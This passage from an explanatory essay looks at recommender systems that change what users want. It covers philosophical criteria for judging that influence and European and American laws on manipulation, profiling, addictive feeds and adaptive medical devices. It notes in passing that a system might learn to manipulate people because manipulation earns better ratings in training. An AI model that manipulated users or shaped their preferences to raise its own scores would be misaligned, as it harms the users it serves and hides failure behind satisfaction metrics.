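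Bob's initial judgement seems the safest standard here, but it can also fail. If Bob already believed the theories when the system learned his preferences, the system would keep showing them to him. If he later began to doubt them, it would steer him back towards them. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even if it made him miserable.

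The numbers don't determine which judgement deserves more weight. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe a case where the influence looks desirable. Suppose the system offers a boy poetry lessons that he dreads at first and then comes to love. Every figure in the table could stay the same, but most people would now side with his later judgement.

Making the system plan less far ahead helps only in some cases. If it planned just one showing ahead under the first rule, it would leave Bob alone, because it would count the loss of 100 and none of the later gains. But a system that plans less far ahead may also choose clickbait, which gets attention now but reduces users' trust in the service later.

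Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious criterion. A system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is acceptable only if every version of the person that could come about would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because the original Bob objects to every showing. Kanwal and Tran expect that the criterion would often lead to inaction in practice.

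This is because each possible version of the person has a veto. The Ruth of September would reject the late-night rain videos, which may be the right result. But if Ruth could have become someone who resented the effort of sleep therapy, that version of her would veto the therapy too. It also isn't obvious what doing nothing would mean for a feed, which has to put its videos in some order. Showing the newest first would also influence people.

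Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts, and find that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain hopeful because people often help one another in acceptable ways without solving this problem.

### Judging by the person's final endorsement

Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint they call reflective endorsement. At some chosen time T, the person looks back over everything that has happened and judges it by the preferences she has then. The system passes if her dissatisfaction is below a set limit:

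D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is the whole history, θ_T is her preferences at time T, and ε is the limit. Her dissatisfaction D is high if she would rather have had some other history that was readily available. This allows for growth, since someone who hated practising the piano can be glad years later that her teacher made her do it.

The constraint is circular because the system helped form the preferences used to judge it. By the end, Bob is happy to have learned about the conspiracies, and Ruth is happy with her rain videos. The result may also depend on when users are asked, and a company that could choose that time, T, might pick the moment when its users were most content.

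Besides capping influence, Kanwal and Tran would forbid a system from increasing, on average, the factual errors that a person's preferences rest on. That would rule out converting Bob to false theories, but it wouldn't affect Ruth's taste for rain. They would also limit the conflict between someone's immediate wants and her deeper values. A feed could meet that limit by helping Ruth put her phone away at eleven, or by wearing down her wish to be someone who keeps to a plan.

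Whether a person endorses the influence in the end is still useful evidence, particularly when they don't. A company that wants approval has a reason to shape its users into people who approve. If Ruth still looks back with regret, something has probably gone wrong. Her approval would count for more if she gave it after several months away from the feed, though her new taste might last through those months too.

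### Whether users lose control

Critics of feeds and targeted adverts often say that users have lost control of themselves. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, sets out the argument: certain sights and sounds capture attention automatically, people can't prevent this, online services exploit it, and a lasting loss of control over one's attention is harmful.

White rejects this argument partly because of newer research on attention. Psychologists used to distinguish sharply between attention that people direct and attention that things capture. They now think that past rewards, emotions and motives also affect where people look, so a notification doesn't simply override a person's control of their attention. White also argues that online adverts are too weak to control anyone. People clicked on 44% of the first banner adverts in 1994 and now click on fewer than 1%. In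 a 2009 study, about 8% of users made 85% of the clicks. But these figures are better evidence about adverts than about feeds, since a feed can keep Ruth awake until two even if she ignores every advert in it.

White thinks the harm is real but that a different mechanism causes it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it "value capture" when a simple measure, usually a number, replaces a richer value in someone's reasoning. For example, a person who buys a step counter to improve her health may end up caring mainly about steps. "Value collapse" follows when she stops paying attention to experiences that would show her what the number leaves out.

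Suppose Ruth's watch gives her a sleep score every morning. She begins to aim for a high score and stops asking herself whether she feels rested. She can still notice that she is tired, but she has less reason to check. She has adopted the service's measure as her own standard, so a good score now satisfies her. This is one way the second premise of the four-step argument could become true without any loss of control.

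The evidence for value collapse is still indirect. White cites an experiment in which people learned to associate a colour with winning money. The colour later slowed them down in an unrelated search task, even though it no longer mattered. This shows that rewards can redirect attention, but that is much less than a change in someone's values, and White accepts that the laboratory was very unlike the online world. Value capture also doesn't require a system that learns, since a simple pedometer could cause it. White suggests that a brand advert does something similar when it leads people to believe that being cool means wearing a certain shoe.

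### Power and legitimacy

Benn and Lazar agree that targeted adverts are generally not much more effective than others, and they think most individuals have only a weak complaint about being nudged into buying a little too much. Their main objection is structural: it concerns how power, knowledge and resources are distributed across society.

One person's data are almost worthless. Benn and Lazar compare users to millions of people who each own a piece of a priceless jigsaw puzzle, with many duplicates of every piece. A collector who buys a full set and does the work of assembling it hasn't obviously cheated any one of them. But the users together made the puzzle possible, and a few companies now own it and decide how to use it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Apple and Google held location data that could have helped explain how the virus spread. Their executives, not elected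 governments, decided how to weigh people's privacy against public health.

The companies also gain the power to influence whole populations. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation" because the chance of changing any one person's behaviour may be small while the effect on the group is still significant. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide a close election. Influence can do damage even when it doesn't work, because people who believe that algorithms are controlling their fellow citizens have less reason to listen to those citizens.

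This objection adds to the four-step argument. If a company's satisfaction figures can't show whether it serves its users, someone has to look for better evidence, and the company, which chose those figures, also holds most of the data. Even if the feed turned out to be good for Ruth, Benn and Lazar could still object that she and the other users had no say in what it was for.

But systems that don't adapt to individuals can also involve unequal power. Newspaper owners and broadcasters have long been able to influence whole populations, and a company that showed the same feed to a billion people might have more power than one that personalised its feed for a thousand. A clearer difference is that outsiders can inspect a broadcast far more easily than millions of personal feeds.

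Benn and Lazar conclude that private companies have acquired a kind of power that individual consent does little to legitimize. Ruth can accept the terms of service for herself, but she can't consent on everyone's behalf to the effects on elections or public debate. The usual solution would be a central authority that holds every company to common standards. Benn and Lazar are wary of that because they think the only thing worse than leaving this power with technology companies would be giving national governments the same access to people's digital lives.

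## Where the law draws lines

Governments have begun to set common standards for systems like Ruth's feed. Officials and courts can't easily check whether a feed changed what Ruth wants, so European and American legislators have built their legal tests on other facts, such as how much harm a system does or what data it uses.

### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. A company that breaks the ban can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

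1. Someone puts an AI system on the market or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

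Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, describes the guidelines as non-binding, so courts may read the Act differently.

The ban is aimed mainly at hidden influence, but the guidelines also cover techniques that people notice and still can't resist. No one has to prove bad intent. A system might learn to manipulate people because manipulation leads to better ratings in training, and the ban can apply even if no engineer wanted that. This avoids the difficulty in Graff's example of Alice, where nobody could say who had meant to exploit her mood. However, if the manipulation is merely incidental, a company that took suitable precautions does not violate the ban.

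Manipulation can break the law without being tailored to individuals, though tailoring can affect how it is proved. Officials normally consider how a technique would affect an average member of the group it targets. If the technique is tailored so closely that its effect on an average member isn't informative, they may consider its effect on a particular individual.

The fourth condition, significant harm, excludes most everyday cases. The Commission classes it as manipulation when a company secretly reads customers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. That is close to Calo's example of the doughnut shop that texts a man when he is least able to resist. But one doughnut is not a significant harm, so the ban wouldn't stop the text. Because the ban depends more on harm than on method, it also wouldn't stop a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques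 to help people quit smoking. The Commission thinks the benefit to their health outweighs some temporary discomfort.

A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm, but not proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission doesn't count loneliness among these weaknesses because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it might still break the first ban. The law still largely separates vulnerable groups from everyone else, a distinction Calo expected personalised persuasion to erode.

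The ban covers Ruth's feed badly. She knows the feed is personalised, and the Commission treats personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion if the algorithm is transparent and users have some control. Officials would also have to link her lost sleep to a manipulative technique, and not just to her hard winter at work. The guidelines mention insomnia as a possible result of addictive design and recognise that psychological harm can build up slowly, so a severe case might qualify. A harm test has the advantage that lost sleep still counts after Ruth has stopped minding it, so the feed can't change the standard by which officials judge it. But if the feed changes her wants without seriously harming her, the ban doesn't apply.

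The ban also applies only to AI, so it doesn't cover a television advert that a company chose because it made viewers anxious, however manipulative. European consumer law covers misleading and aggressive commercial practices whether or not they use AI, and it does not require significant harm.

### European rules on profiling

Several rules in the EU's Digital Services Act restrict profiling whether or not it is shown to cause harm. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone, such as their interests. Online platforms may not show a user adverts based on profiling if they are reasonably certain that the user is a minor. They may not show anyone adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a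 version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling.

To enforce the rule on minors, a regulator has to show that the platform used a child's personal data to choose an advert and was reasonably certain she was a minor. It doesn't matter whether the advert was hidden or harmful, or what the advertiser wanted. A company therefore couldn't use a girl's data to choose an advert for a book she would love. This rule alone wouldn't stop it from showing every child the same advert designed to make children feel unpopular, although other laws may.

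The option of a feed without profiling has a different weakness because users have to choose it. Ruth might have chosen it in September, but by December she likes the feed she has. Switching may also come too late, since in the experiment on X the algorithm's influence outlasted the switch to a chronological feed.

### "Addictive feeds" in New York and California

New York and California each passed a law on "addictive feeds" in 2024, with nearly identical definitions. Neither law requires proof that a feed is addictive. Under California's Senate Bill 976, a feed counts as addictive if the service selects or ranks posts by other users based, even partly, on information that the user provided or that is otherwise associated with the user or the user's device. Among other exceptions, a service can show posts from an account the user has asked to see, or use information that it doesn't keep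 and that is unrelated to the user's past activity.

Companies need a parent's consent before they knowingly give such a feed to anyone under 18. In California they must also let parents limit the time a child spends on it, with a default of one hour a day. From 1 January 2027 they must check users' ages there too. New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which the office proposed in September 2025.

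Data use is easier to prove than addiction, and American courts have resisted laws that ban effects such as addiction. *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that blocked an Arkansas ban on practices that "evoke" addiction or compulsive behaviour in minors. The judge found the ban too vague, partly because a platform could be liable for addicting a single child even if it couldn't have foreseen the effect. CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction* reports that a federal appeals court also objected to parts of another California law as too vague. Those parts restricted data uses that could harm children's health or well-being, and "dark patterns", designs that impair users' choices. Europe's ban on manipulation also depends on effects, so a similar American law might fail for the same reason.

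The data test can include harmless feeds and miss adaptive systems. Suppose a site stores each user's home town and always shows posts from that town first. For Leo, who is fifteen, this counts as an "addictive feed" under the definition, although it follows a fixed rule and learns nothing from what he does. If Leo instead spends his evenings talking to a chatbot that remembers his worries, the definition doesn't seem to apply, because the chatbot writes its own replies and the law covers media that users create or share.

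### Whether a personalised feed is speech

Google, Meta and TikTok have challenged California's law under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2024, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court indicated that platforms express themselves when they remove or demote posts they disapprove of. It left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In September 2025, an appeals court let the restrictions on feeds stand in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025), a case brought by a trade association whose members include Google and Meta. Those two companies and TikTok, which isn't a member, then brought their own cases, with evidence about how their feeds work.

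The federal judge Edward Davila (2026), in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, ruled against them in August. Meta's software estimates how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and combines such estimates into a single score. Davila contrasted this with removing hate speech, which expresses a company's judgement about that speech. A company that shows cat videos to people who watch them may have no opinion about cats. He described the feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

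The companies argued that people are still responsible for the message, because engineers decide what the software should maximise. Davila replied that the companies decide only to show users whatever will interest them, and an algorithm then works out what that is.

The mirror is a poor comparison if feeds can change what people want. A mirror couldn't have shifted the priorities of users on X in one direction. Changing what people want doesn't make a feed speech, since a drug can do that without telling anyone anything. But the defence of California's law doesn't fit well with the reason for it. The legislature acted because it thought these feeds had a powerful effect on children, while Davila upheld the restrictions partly by accepting the state's description of the feeds as passive.

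In *Meta, Google, and TikTok sue California AG over teen social media law*, Silberling quotes a TikTok spokesperson who says that bookshops and television networks also select material to suit their customers' preferences. On Davila's reasoning, the comparison works only if the feed resembles a bookseller who has a view about the books. A bookseller who chose books based only on predicted sales would be a harder case.

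Others object on behalf of the users. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Mackey (2026) argues in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* that the law interferes with teenagers' right to receive what other people post. Davila answers that teenagers can still search for those posts. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, thinks the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful material efficiently. Searching also works best for people who already know what they want, so it is a weak substitute for a feed that introduces them to something new.

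Davila's ruling is preliminary, and further evidence could change the result. The appeals court will probably hear arguments in spring 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). California has also passed a stricter law, Assembly Bill 1709, which bans personalised feeds and autoplay for users under 16. TikTok says the ban applies even if a parent consents. The three companies sued in November to stop it. Atkins's *Calif. Won't Delay Social Media Law Amid Tech Cos.' Suits* (2026) reports that the state refused on 3 December to delay enforcement beyond 1 January.

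### Approving a medical device's changes in advance

Medical regulators approve a device based on evidence about how it works, but software that learns may soon work differently. Patients could wait months for an improvement if the company had to seek approval for every significant update, but the original approval would mean little if the company could change the software freely.

In 2022 the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the specific changes the company expects to make and assess their benefits and risks. The plan should also explain how the company will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each new version. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes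 without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

Suppose a company makes a wristband that detects when an insomnia patient is awake and adjusts her treatment. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software twice a year on recordings from new patients. Each new version would have to detect at least 90% of wakings in recordings that the company had kept out of the training data, and work as well as the old version for elderly patients. If a version failed, patients would keep the old one. If the company wanted to treat depression with the wristband, it would need a new approval. (The device and figures are invented.)

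The manual for Ruth's sleep therapy fixed the exercises. The wristband's plan lets the treatment change but fixes the limits of the change and the test that each version must pass, so the company can't later count a version as a success because patients wore the wristband more often. The plan therefore keeps a standard that the system can't rewrite as it learns, the part of a protocol that matters most to the four-step argument about satisfied users. A plan can even let software adapt differently to different patients, if the FDA has approved how it will do so.

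Some adaptive devices don't need a plan. The adaptive brain stimulator, for example, does only what regulators approved it to do, because its rule stays the same.

A plan protects patients less well against changes that nobody thought to test for. Suppose the wristband comes with a chatbot that comforts patients when they wake, and an update makes it so comforting that they stop calling their friends. The update could pass every test of sleep and still change whom they turn to for help. The FDA could ask for a test of this if somebody thought of it, but the published studies of adaptive brain devices that Haag and colleagues reviewed rarely examined such effects. A video company that offered similar comfort as entertainment would not need a plan.

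### How much of the loop the rules cover

| Rule | What decides the case | Individualisation | Speed | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act bans | Manipulation or exploitation, and significant harm | Can affect the proof | No test | Effect on the person |
| Digital Services Act rules on profiling | Use of personal data | Yes | No test | Use of the person's data |
| "Addictive feed" laws | Use of data about the user | Yes | Indirectly, through time limits | Use of the person's data |
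| FDA change plans | Whether updates follow the approved plan | Allowed within the plan | Updates wait for tests | Only effects that the tests measure |

The law addresses individualisation best, because a company's records can show whether it used someone's data. It regulates speed mostly indirectly. California's ban on autoplay reduces how often a feed acts on a child, and an FDA plan can reduce how often software updates. Neither limits how fast a person's preferences may drift.

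These laws treat the two directions of influence separately. The rules on profiling and addictive feeds cover how people influence the system, and the AI Act's bans cover how the system influences people. None of them requires proof that the two influences form a loop. That makes the rules easier to enforce, since even researchers have rarely measured a whole loop, but it also means that regulators don't have to look for one.

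The Digital Services Act comes closest, through a separate duty on the largest platforms to assess how their recommenders contribute to "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to take steps to reduce them. An assessment could follow users for months and examine how their choices and the feed changed each other. But the duty concerns risks across society, so Ruth couldn't use it to find out what had happened to her own bedtime. The company also does the first assessment itself.
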